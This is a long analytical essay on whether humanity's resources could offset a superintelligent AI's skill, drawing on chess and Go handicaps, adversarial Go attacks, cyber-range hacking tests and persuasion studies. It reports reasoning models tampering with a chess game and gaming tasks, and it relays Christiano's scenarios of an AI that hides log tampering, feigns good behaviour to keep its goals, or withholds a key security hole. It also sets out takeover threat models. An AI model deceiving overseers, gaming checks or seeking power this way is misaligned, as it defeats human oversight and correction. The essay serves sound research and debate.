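Opponent modelling can also help the weaker side. The essay on Stockfish's blind spots shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. A person can easily see that it is a draw, but Stockfish rates it as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the draw allowed after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela does no better. The essay argues that this hardly matters, because Stockfish still beats everyone, and an AI could likewise have odd gaps in its abilities and still win a fight with humanity. Such positions are rare in chess, but in Go,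 researchers found a weakness that an opponent can trigger on purpose.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program they trained solely to beat KataGo in games without a handicap. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves.

The result was the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's evaluation shows almost no risk of capture until it is too late to save the ring.

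*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacker won every game when KataGo played without search, at about the level of a top European professional. It won 96% of games when KataGo simulated 4,096 moves before each move it played, and 72% when KataGo simulated 10 million. The attacker simulated only 600, and its training used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Without further training, it also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that the best human players would struggle to beat once in a hundred games. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied the method and then repeatedly beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help.

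These attackers are poor Go players. Gleave said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024 that the team had beaten the latest ones "fairly easily". Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who doesn't know the trick. No set of Elo ratings can describe this circle, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the next.

The weakness has also been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had already tried one, adding positions from known attacks to its training. In another, the researchers alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds.

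| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with attack positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 512 | 81% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 42% |

The third defence was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network that the researchers hoped would be better at detecting patterns across the whole board. Scientific American reported that an attacker still beat it in 78% of games.

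The defences did help. The programs rarely lost to the attackers they had trained against, and more search made the new attacks less successful. But the new attackers needed little computing power. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat. Most of them won with variants of the cyclic attack that look much the same to a person and are no harder to defend against, yet each variant worked as if KataGo had never been trained against anything similar. Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

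This is better news for humanity than any result from the odds games, because the weaker side needed no handicap. But the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not learn between games. Pelrine also learned the method from a program that had already found it. People might be able to test a dangerous AI in the same way before it could act freely. Testing it afterwards would be much harder, particularly if the AI kept changing or was also looking for weaknesses in people.

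### No fixed exchange rate

If a handicap were an exchange rate between skill and resources, a point of material would be worth about the same number of Elo points in every pairing. It isn't, even within chess:

| Players | Handicap | Elo points per point of material |
|---|---|---|
| Average eight-year-olds | Knight | about 17 |
| Leela's odds network and people on Lichess | Various | about 70 |
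| Kaufman and his students | Knight | about 200 |
| Stockfish 14 and titotal | Queen | about 310 |
| Players near International Master level | Knight | about 330 |

These figures are rough, but even large errors would not explain a twentyfold range. Kaufman's figures are one expert's judgement. The 70 comes from Lc0 and measures the difference between one handicap and the next, so it may not apply to the first piece removed.

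The starting position matters as well. In the forum thread *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (2020), the programmer Ed Schröder had Stockfish 11 give knight odds to other engines in games that began from randomly chosen openings. One of them, Arasan, had a rating nearly 300 points above Carlsen's, yet it only broke even in the fastest match. When Schröder switched to more sensible openings but kept the same engines and handicap, Arasan's score at the same time limit rose from 56.5% to 86.5%, and that of a weaker engine, Fruit, rose from 13.5% to 69.5%. Kaufman estimated that the change of openings was worth about 270 Elo points.

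The lead that the weaker side needs, T(s) in the earlier notation, therefore can't depend only on the skill gap, s. When Leela used ordinary search at queen odds, it won fewer games examining 20,000 positions than examining 800, although the extra search should have made it stronger at ordinary chess. A smaller lead was thus enough to beat it. KataGo had far more general skill than the opponent using the cyclic attack, yet that opponent needed no lead to win. T depends on who the two players are, what each knows about the other, and where the game starts.

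We therefore cannot use a break-even handicap from chess to work out how many resources humanity would need against an AI of a given intelligence. If people had studied the AI and found a weakness they could reliably exploit, a small lead might be enough. But people might need a much larger lead than we would expect from the AI's general ability if it had learned a great deal about them and they knew little about it.

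## What changes when the rules are open?

Critics of the handicap argument think chess is unusually favorable to the weaker side because a player usually has only a few dozen legal moves to choose from. An AI in conflict with people could send messages, spend money, break into computers, design machines, or do something nobody has thought of.

### The argument from the size of the action space

A player's action space is the set of all moves open to that player. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) it is tiny, and anyone who has learned the game can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. In chess it is larger, and skill counts for more. Critics say skill counts for even more in Go, where the first player has 361 points to choose from. They extend this pattern to the real world, where nobody could list all the possible moves, and conclude that skill should count for most there.

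Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, made this argument in reply to Ted Sanders. Sanders had posted the AlphaZero passage from his paper with Allyn-Feuer as *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is narrow AI, which does only one kind of task). Yudkowsky wrote that complicated, poorly understood domains put weaker minds at a greater disadvantage than chess does. He put noughts and crosses at one extreme, since a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program at it. The other extreme was a war between modern Russia and the whole 11th-century world, which Russia would easily win with tanks and, if need be, nuclear weapons. He placed chess between the two, but "most of the way toward Tic-Tac-Toe".

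Some of titotal's readers made the same objection. One compared people in the real world to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. As evidence that skill beats resources in the real world, this reader noted that the Chinese government had far more money than OpenAI but could not match its language models. Another reader pointed out that China had not spent most of its money on trying to match them, so the example is little evidence of what its resources could have done.

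In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue at length that humanity would lose. The objections they address include the claims that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics and that it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead.

### Does a bigger board reward skill?

The argument depends on skill becoming more valuable as the number of possible moves grows. Larger versions of noughts and crosses show that this doesn't always happen.

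Suppose the board is five squares by five, and a player needs five in a row to win. There are now 25 opening moves instead of nine, and the number of orders in which the players could fill the board rises from 362,880 to about 1.6 × 10^25. Yet a player who knows the following table can never lose:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | centre | 9 | 3 |
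| 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Each number appears twice. When the opponent takes a numbered square, the player takes the other square with the same number. If that square is already taken, or the opponent has taken the centre, the player can move anywhere. Every row, column and long diagonal includes both squares of some pair. The opponent can never get both, so they can't complete a line, however intelligent they are. If a win takes nine in a row, a similar method guarantees a draw even on an infinite board, where every turn offers infinitely many moves.

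If the ordinary three-by-three board gains one more column, and three in a row is still enough to win, the first player can force a win by making two threats at once, because the opponent can block only one. Three extra squares change the result here, even though infinitely many make no difference in the other game. The result depends on whether the new squares make a winning plan possible. Such a plan gives the more skilled side an advantage only if the other side has not found it too.

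The same point holds for moves that are good but not decisive. Suppose one side can examine 10 options and the other 1,000, each drawn at random from a huge list, and both pick the best they see. If the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first side's best option will be worth 0.91 on average and the second side's 0.999, so examining a hundred times as many options gains the second side only about 10%. Now suppose that every option is worth at least 1, that one in 100 is worth more than 10, and that one in 10,000 is worth more than 100 (in general, a share 1/x² is worth more than x). The averages are then about 5.7 and 56, so the second side does ten times as well. The second side's advantage depends on how common exceptionally good options are, and not on the length of the list, provided the list is much longer than 1,000.

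Chess seems to have few such options left for programs to discover. Sanders points out that AlphaZero, which learned without seeing any human games, rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. It found no secret shortcuts to victory, and most of its moves made sense to experts. One reply to Sanders observed that Go programs did play openings that people had thought were bad, such as invading a corner very early. That fits the critics' ordering of the two games, but human players have since copied these openings.

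Handicaps provide another rough check on whether Go rewards skill more than chess does. Shin Jinseo's two stones against KataGo were worth about 17 points, or 9% of half the board. Blass guessed that the best chess players would need a handicap of between two pawns and a knight in a classical game, which is 5 to 8% of the value of one side's pieces. The Go figure comes from a three-game match, the chess figure is a guess, and a point in Go is not the same thing as a point in chess, so the comparison can't show which game rewards skill more. But it gives no sign that Go rewards skill much more than chess.

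A large action space can also hide the stronger side's weaknesses. A poor player beat the far stronger KataGo with the cyclic attack, a plan that KataGo had missed. The critics are right that the world allows many more moves than chess, but their conclusion also depends on there being many powerful moves that an AI would find and people would not.

### Moves outside the rules

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the term "ludic fallacy" for the mistake of using games, with their fixed rules and known odds, as models of real life. It is a mistake partly because a real-life opponent may be able to change the game itself. In a chess game played without its queen, a more general system with access to the computer running the game might be able to put the queen back on the board, which Stockfish cannot do.

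In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, found that some reasoning models tampered with the game when they were losing to a strong chess engine. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem before they answer.

These models were weaker at chess than the engine, but its greater skill did not protect it. Open rules therefore favour the side that can find and use a move outside the original game, which is not always the side that plays that game better. The losing side has the most reason to look for such a move. If humanity's resources would decide an ordinary conflict, the AI would be the losing side and would have that reason.

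One chess experiment is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looks for the same tendency in eight other settings. Specification gaming means scoring well by doing something that the system's developers or users did not intend. In one setting, a model acting as a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant had to decide whether its user should read a colleague's message recommending a different email assistant. The researchers compared how often it hid that message with how often it hid a similar one about a Slack assistant.

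All the leading models they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reasoning training through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and by 43% in the others. The models had trained heavily on coding problems, which may explain the difference.

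More time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed their tasks more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting it give up, greatly reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

This is good evidence that training can teach models to look beyond the moves their designers had in mind, but much weaker evidence about how a model would do against people trying to stop it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added the loopholes on purpose, chose ones that took little ability to exploit, and had nobody defending them. They acknowledge that this simple design could miss more complex behaviour in the strongest models.

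Outside a game, an opponent can also interfere with how the other side thinks. In chess, a player's brain is off the board and safe from attack. One of titotal's readers imagined a version of Stockfish that calculates at full speed only while its king, queen, bishops and knights stand close together. Anyone playing against it would try to scatter those pieces, even if that meant losing material, because scattering them would make the engine stupider. The reader thought human governments have this weakness, since they make decisions through officials, communications and institutions that can all be attacked.

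### Play without turns

Taking turns protects slower players. Another of titotal's readers observed that a chess program that thinks a thousand times faster than a person must still wait for the person to move. In a conflict without turns, it might make a thousand moves for each one the person makes. People did much better against Leela when they had longer to think, but even in blitz, Leela could not move during their turns.

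A chess variant called monster chess shows how much one extra move per turn can help. White has only a king and four pawns against Black's full set of pieces, which is 4 points of material against 39, but White makes two moves every turn. If only the two kings are left, White can easily force checkmate, whereas ordinary chess would be a draw. A king that moves twice threatens every square within two steps, up to 24 squares instead of eight, and can trap the other king in a corner without help.

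Outside games, many actions take time no matter how fast the planner thinks. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for materials and the results of experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster but has to wait just as long would finish in a little over 40 days, about 2.5 times as fast. If only one of the 100 days were spent waiting, the AI would finish about 91 times as fast. Speed should therefore help an AI much more in breaking into computers than in building factories, and the AI would have reason to fight where it had to wait least. People can automate some of their defences, but they would then be trusting machines to respond before anyone had checked the decision.

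StarCraft, which has no turns, could help separate speed from skill. One of titotal's readers suggested limiting a StarCraft program to fewer actions than a human player makes. If it still won, its advantage would have to come from better decisions. The reader expected intelligence to matter much less under such a limit, because fewer plans would work.

### Moves that nobody had before

Chess players cannot invent a new piece during a game, but in real conflicts, inventions create moves that did not exist when the conflict began. Yudkowsky's example of Russia against the 11th century shows how decisive these inventions can be. An 11th-century general could have planned perfectly with the weapons of the day and still been unable to stop a tank.

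The example does not show that intelligence alone produces such an advantage. As Yudkowsky notes, the two populations are the same species. Russia would win because it has inherited centuries of discoveries and owns the factories and weapons that came from them. In another reply to *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, 200 people arrive in the 11th century with modern knowledge and nothing else. It is much less obvious that they could conquer the world. An AI with no factories of its own would also lack industry, but it would arrive in a world that already had modern factories, laboratories and computers. It would need to gain the use of other people's industry instead of spending generations building its own.

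Sanders doubts that an AI's inventions would be so strange. An AI would need energy from sources we already know, such as sunlight or nuclear fuel, and its engines would face the same limits on efficiency as ours. He expects that an AI asked to design a fusion power plant would start from known methods of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and then choose experiments to improve its designs. It might do all this better than people, but he does not expect it to produce a perfect design after a moment's thought.

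That is a good reason to expect delays, but not to expect weak inventions. An 11th-century soldier might well have recognised a tank as an armoured wagon with a weapon, but he would still have lost to it. One reply to Sanders argued that living things, which are built from molecular machines, already show how much the laws of physics allow. An AI that knew this would have little reason to limit itself to ordinary factories.

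Living cells prove that tiny machines can copy themselves using common materials, but we can't infer from them how many experiments an AI would need before it could design useful machines of its own, or whether it could run those experiments unnoticed. A further reply was that extra intelligence might stop helping sooner in complicated domains than in simple ones, which partly reverses the critics' argument. Knowing the number of possible actions isn't enough to decide whether this is right, because the answer depends on how many of them are exceptionally good.

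### People can change the rules too

Open rules are open to people as well as to an AI. A chess player with an extra queen cannot stop the game and ban a dangerous move, but a government can sometimes do something similar. Two of titotal's readers argued over how much this helps, using the example of Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's plan to forge British banknotes during the Second World War.

The first reader thought that the plan came close to wrecking Britain's economy. Germany could have secretly made some people rich and then spread more and more forged money, eventually dropping it on cities from the air, until nobody could trust the currency. The reader believed the Germans held back because they feared Britain would do the same to them. The reader argued that human institutions are full of such weaknesses and have survived because no inhuman opponent has ever tried to exploit them.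 An AI only slightly smarter than people, but with a coherent plan, might then win.

The second reader replied that a country can change the rules of its money rather than follow them until the country collapses. The British government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issued a new note harder to forge. Similarly, someone who learned to turn lead into gold would not destroy an economy based on gold, because governments could stop tying their currencies to it.

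The history fits the second reader's view better. According to the Bank of England, the forgers never worked out the numbering system for British notes, so they had to reuse serial numbers from genuine ones. In 1943 a clerk at the Bank checked a note that had passed through a British bank in Morocco and found in the ledgers that the Bank had already paid out on a note with that number. Once the Bank knew the problem was widespread, it withdrew every note worth more than £5. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Germany bought some imports with forged money but never carried out the plan to drop notes over Britain. When another of titotal's readers asked for evidence that fear of retaliation had prevented the drop, the first reader could not find a clear source.

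Changing the rules did have drawbacks for Britain. The Bank did not reintroduce a £10 note until 1964 or a £50 note until 1981, and forged notes kept turning up for years after the war. The defence also relied on a clerk noticing the fraud in time to respond, and a much faster opponent might leave less time. An opponent that could alter the ledgers as well as forge the notes might have gone unnoticed.

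How well people could respond in this way depends on the kind of rule the AI is exploiting. Governments can cancel a currency, close a bank account or revoke a password, because those things work only as long as people accept them. A new weapon discovered by an AI would work whether or not people accepted it, so they would have to destroy it, keep the AI from getting the materials to build it, or invent a defence.

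## Does extra skill keep paying in long and uncertain tasks?

If extra skill stopped helping beyond some point, an AI far past that point would gain little from more intelligence. In the earlier notation, T(s), the lead in resources that people need, would stop rising as the skill gap s grew. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that something like this happens in tasks that take years and involve many people. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it would have much of an advantage at the long-range planning that they think taking over the world requires.

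### Two firms

Barak and Edelman sort tasks by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before construction starts, and a programmer can test software by running it. But the only way to properly test a ten-year plan for a company is to follow it for ten years. They call an AI "short-term" if it only does work that can be judged soon, and "long-term" if it pursues plans that run for years.

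People in a real conflict could use AI themselves, unlike a chess player facing an engine. The contest that matters would then be between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. Since both firms have excellent engineers, the all-AI firm wins easily only if its chief executive is far better than a well-advised human.

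An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and show how this would raise the firm's market share. A human executive can follow that reasoning and check the result. To do much better than a human with such an adviser, an AI chief executive would need plans that no human could follow, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous tree of replies. Barak and Edelman think such plans rarely succeed outside games, because they depend on too many predictions about people and events that turn out wrong. They also doubt that a company's board would follow a plan it couldn't understand.

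Barak and Edelman argue that a powerful AI with long-term goals could take control only if it were so much better in several key fields that people with short-term AI couldn't keep up. They grant for the sake of argument that a successful long-term AI could exist, but they see little evidence that it would dominate in this way.

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about human planners comes from the Swedish army's cognitive tests of its recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, companies would pick their leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

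Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, thought this was the weakest part of the essay. Companies choose their leaders imperfectly, experience matters a great deal, and one test misses many kinds of mental ability. The Swedish figures also show some return to ability, since chief executives of larger companies have higher average scores. All the scores fall within the human range. In the discussion that followed, Barak accepted that they could not rule out a sudden gain from intelligence far above that range, though he saw no evidence for one.

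### Why a better forecast buys days

The argument has a firmer basis in the study of chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow until two nearly identical situations lead to unrelated outcomes. Weather is the standard example. Suppose a forecast starts with a small error e, and the error doubles every d days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit L, which happens after

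t = d × log₂(L/e) days

Halving the starting error adds d days to the useful forecast, however good it already was. If errors double every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems, and the starting error is a hundredth of the limit, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds 20 days, and making it a million times smaller adds 40. Forecasting a year ahead would require a starting error about 10^53 times smaller. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones.

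Google DeepMind's hurricane model suggests how far a real advance can extend a forecast. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, AFP reported in November 2026 in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools, but the gain is one day, and nobody expects the next model to forecast next year's storms one by one. An extra day is still very useful to a city deciding whether to evacuate. The example isn't a clean test of the formula, since a hurricane forecast can also go wrong because the model represents storms badly.

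How far this applies to human affairs is less clear. Nobody knows how quickly errors in predicting a war or an election double, or whether they grow this way at all. One reader of the essay objected that economic output and technology have grown for centuries without becoming unpredictable, so a better planner could profit from these trends. Barak replied that simple rules already capture the predictable part of such trends. That seems right for extending a growth curve, but much less so for working out which technology to build next.

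A planner who can keep adjusting also doesn't need to see very far ahead. A driver on a 500-mile trip can't predict the traffic or the gusts of wind, but gets there by correcting the steering every second. In such tasks, being better at each step can matter more as the task gets longer. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such projects, while someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37%, about 60 times as many. Extra skill therefore helps a lot in long tasks that depend on getting many manageable steps right, but little in those whose outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee.

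### Takeover without grand strategy

Christiano agreed with much of the essay. He too expected AI to be strongest at short, well-defined tasks, and he was sceptical of stories in which an AI outwits humanity with an incomprehensible master plan. He disagreed mainly by arguing that an AI could take over without being better than people at long-range planning.

He gave the example of a company that trains an AI to write code for its servers. Reading the code isn't enough to judge it, so the company also runs it, monitors the servers and looks at what users say in the first hour. Code that works well scores highly, but so does code that hides its own faults or tampers with the logs. The company later discovers part of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it. This could produce an AI that doesn't tamper, or one that tampers only when nobody will ever find out. The second AI has acquired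 a long-term goal, although the company only wanted short-term work, and it can use its short-term skills in coding and concealment to protect itself.

Christiano described another way the same result could come about. An AI that happened to have some long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well, to keep its developers from changing that goal. Its good behaviour would look the same as that of an AI that only wanted to do the task.

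Either way, the danger comes from how much work people hand over to AI. If AI systems did most of the world's short-term work, people would rely on them to catch and contain other AI systems, and they might help those systems instead. Christiano guessed that tampering had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. He put the overall risk of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%.

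Edelman thought businesses would have their own reasons to stop the tampering, because an AI that cheats costs its employer money, much as a dishonest employee does. Barak added that a power-seeking AI with no advantage in long-term planning would be one more power-seeker in a world that already has many. That answer is reasonable if the AI is about as capable as its rivals in other ways, but less reassuring if it is far better than they are at some short but very important task, most obviously hacking.

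### Breaking into a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A moderate lead in average steps thus separated a model that sometimes finished from one that never did.

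The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help.

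| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the success rate went from zero to 100% in a few months. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, but even a rise from zero to 74% would be very steep.

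The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, like an intruder who already had a foothold but no passwords. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and the institute regards its results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

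Zero Energy is more like a chess problem than a chess game, because it has no active defenders to change the position while the attacker works. The test doesn't measure how the models would do against a security team trying to find and remove them. It also doesn't compare them with human hackers, since the institute published no human results for the range. It does show that more capable models do much better at this kind of work, even when it takes many hours and involves original research. An attempted break-in usually gives a quick and clear result, and on a network that nobody is watching, a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker.

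### Changing people's minds

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence helps much in manipulating people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little a large advantage in intelligence achieves. A reader replied that a dog is hard to persuade because it cannot follow an argument, whereas people can.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports the reader's view. In most of its roughly 19,000 text conversations, either an AI or a person tried to persuade a British participant to support a particular policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the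 topics, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each shift is relative to a chat unrelated to politics. In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In a later experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking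 to a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from its speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in its conversations from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds, and the number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. So the AI's advantage may have come from making many more arguments than the debaters, rather than from choosing better ones.

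But the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

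A slower, more secretive campaign achieved even less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as campaign advertisements move voters' opinions of a candidate. The margin of error just reaches zero, and the effect didn't clearly grow over time. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved people's views about ten times as far.

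The 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, however often the subject came up, so it partly reflects how few chances the chatbot had to persuade them. The two papers also use different scales and topics, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, both results fit Barak and Edelman's view of long horizons better than their joke about the dog. AI is already better than experts at persuading someone in a 15-minute text conversation, but neither experiment produced a large change that lasted for months.

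That is good news for anyone worried about an AI slowly shifting the opinions of a whole country. It matters less if an AI needs one employee to approve a payment this afternoon, because the effect only has to last until then. The experiments didn't test requests like that, and people might resist them much more strongly than an argument about policy.

### Work without an answer key

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into Zero Energy in every run, did much worse at the everyday work of a research organisation. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the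 two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

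In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer reliably, and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how quickly people and organisations change.

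Barak and Edelman had given a reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning works only if the system succeeds often enough to be rewarded. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts will reach the reward, but only about one in 23,000 1,000-step attempts will, which leaves the system almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero could avoid much of this problem because a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a company or a war. Developers can also reward progress along the way, but only where they can recognise it.

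Epoch's employees outperformed the models on open-ended work, so the tasks evidently do reward some kind of skill, which the models lacked. The results therefore don't show that extra skill is of little use in such work. This matters for the handicap argument. If open-ended tasks reward skill only up to a point, people will stay competitive at them however good AI becomes. But people's advantage may instead exist simply because developers haven't found a good way to train AI for these tasks, in which case it will last only until they do. Weather forecasting has a limit of the first sort, which comes from the atmosphere and applies to every forecaster. Epoch's study gives no evidence of a similar limit on choosing a research question or judging a draft.

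### When one side can pick its tasks

Judging by these contests, extra skill helps most where feedback is fast and clear and failed attempts have minor consequences, as in breaking into an unwatched network. Skill and speed also help in persuading someone within a single conversation, but less. Skill helps least in predicting a chaotic system far ahead, and there is little sign so far that it helps much in permanently changing a population's opinions. We have no measurements of how much it helps in the strategy of a long war against an opponent who adapts.

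Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest where an AI would have to win by long-range foresight. But an AI that knew its own strengths would avoid depending on foresight. One reader of their essay wrote that if a superintelligent AI has no advantage in complex long-term plans, it will make simple short-term ones, starting by breaking into as many computers as it can. We then need to know how much the AI gains from skill in the tasks it chooses, and we can learn little about that from the average over all tasks.

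Some tasks would be hard for an AI to avoid, though. Stolen passwords and money don't by themselves give it power stations or factories, or the lasting cooperation of the people who run them. The handicap argument works only if every route to the AI's goal includes a slow and unpredictable stage, and people notice in time that the AI has reached it. They would then have a chance to use their resources.

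People can also use AI in the tasks where extra skill helps most. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, a company with a network like Zero Energy could have a model attack it every week for less than $9,000 a year, and fix whatever the model found. Attackers could run the same tests, so the company would still have to fix each hole before someone else used it. The company would also have to trust the model. Christiano's objection applies here, because a model that shared the attacker's aims could report most of the holes it found and omit the most important one.

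## Can the side with fewer resources choose where to fight?

Chess players cannot choose where to fight, because both armies stand on the same 64 squares. An AI that was much better at breaking into networks than at running factories would have more choice, because it could attack the networks and leave the factories alone. Two simple models of conflict, both about a century old, give an idea of how much that choice helps.

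### A hundred against three hundred

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the older model during the First World War. Suppose R red units fight G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units per hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The numbers then change at these rates:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

MacKay explains in *Lanchester combat models* (2005) that dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity starts out positive, it stays positive, so only green can run out of units. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality (the rate at which each unit destroys enemies) times the square of its numbers, which is known as Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also has more units to absorb damage.

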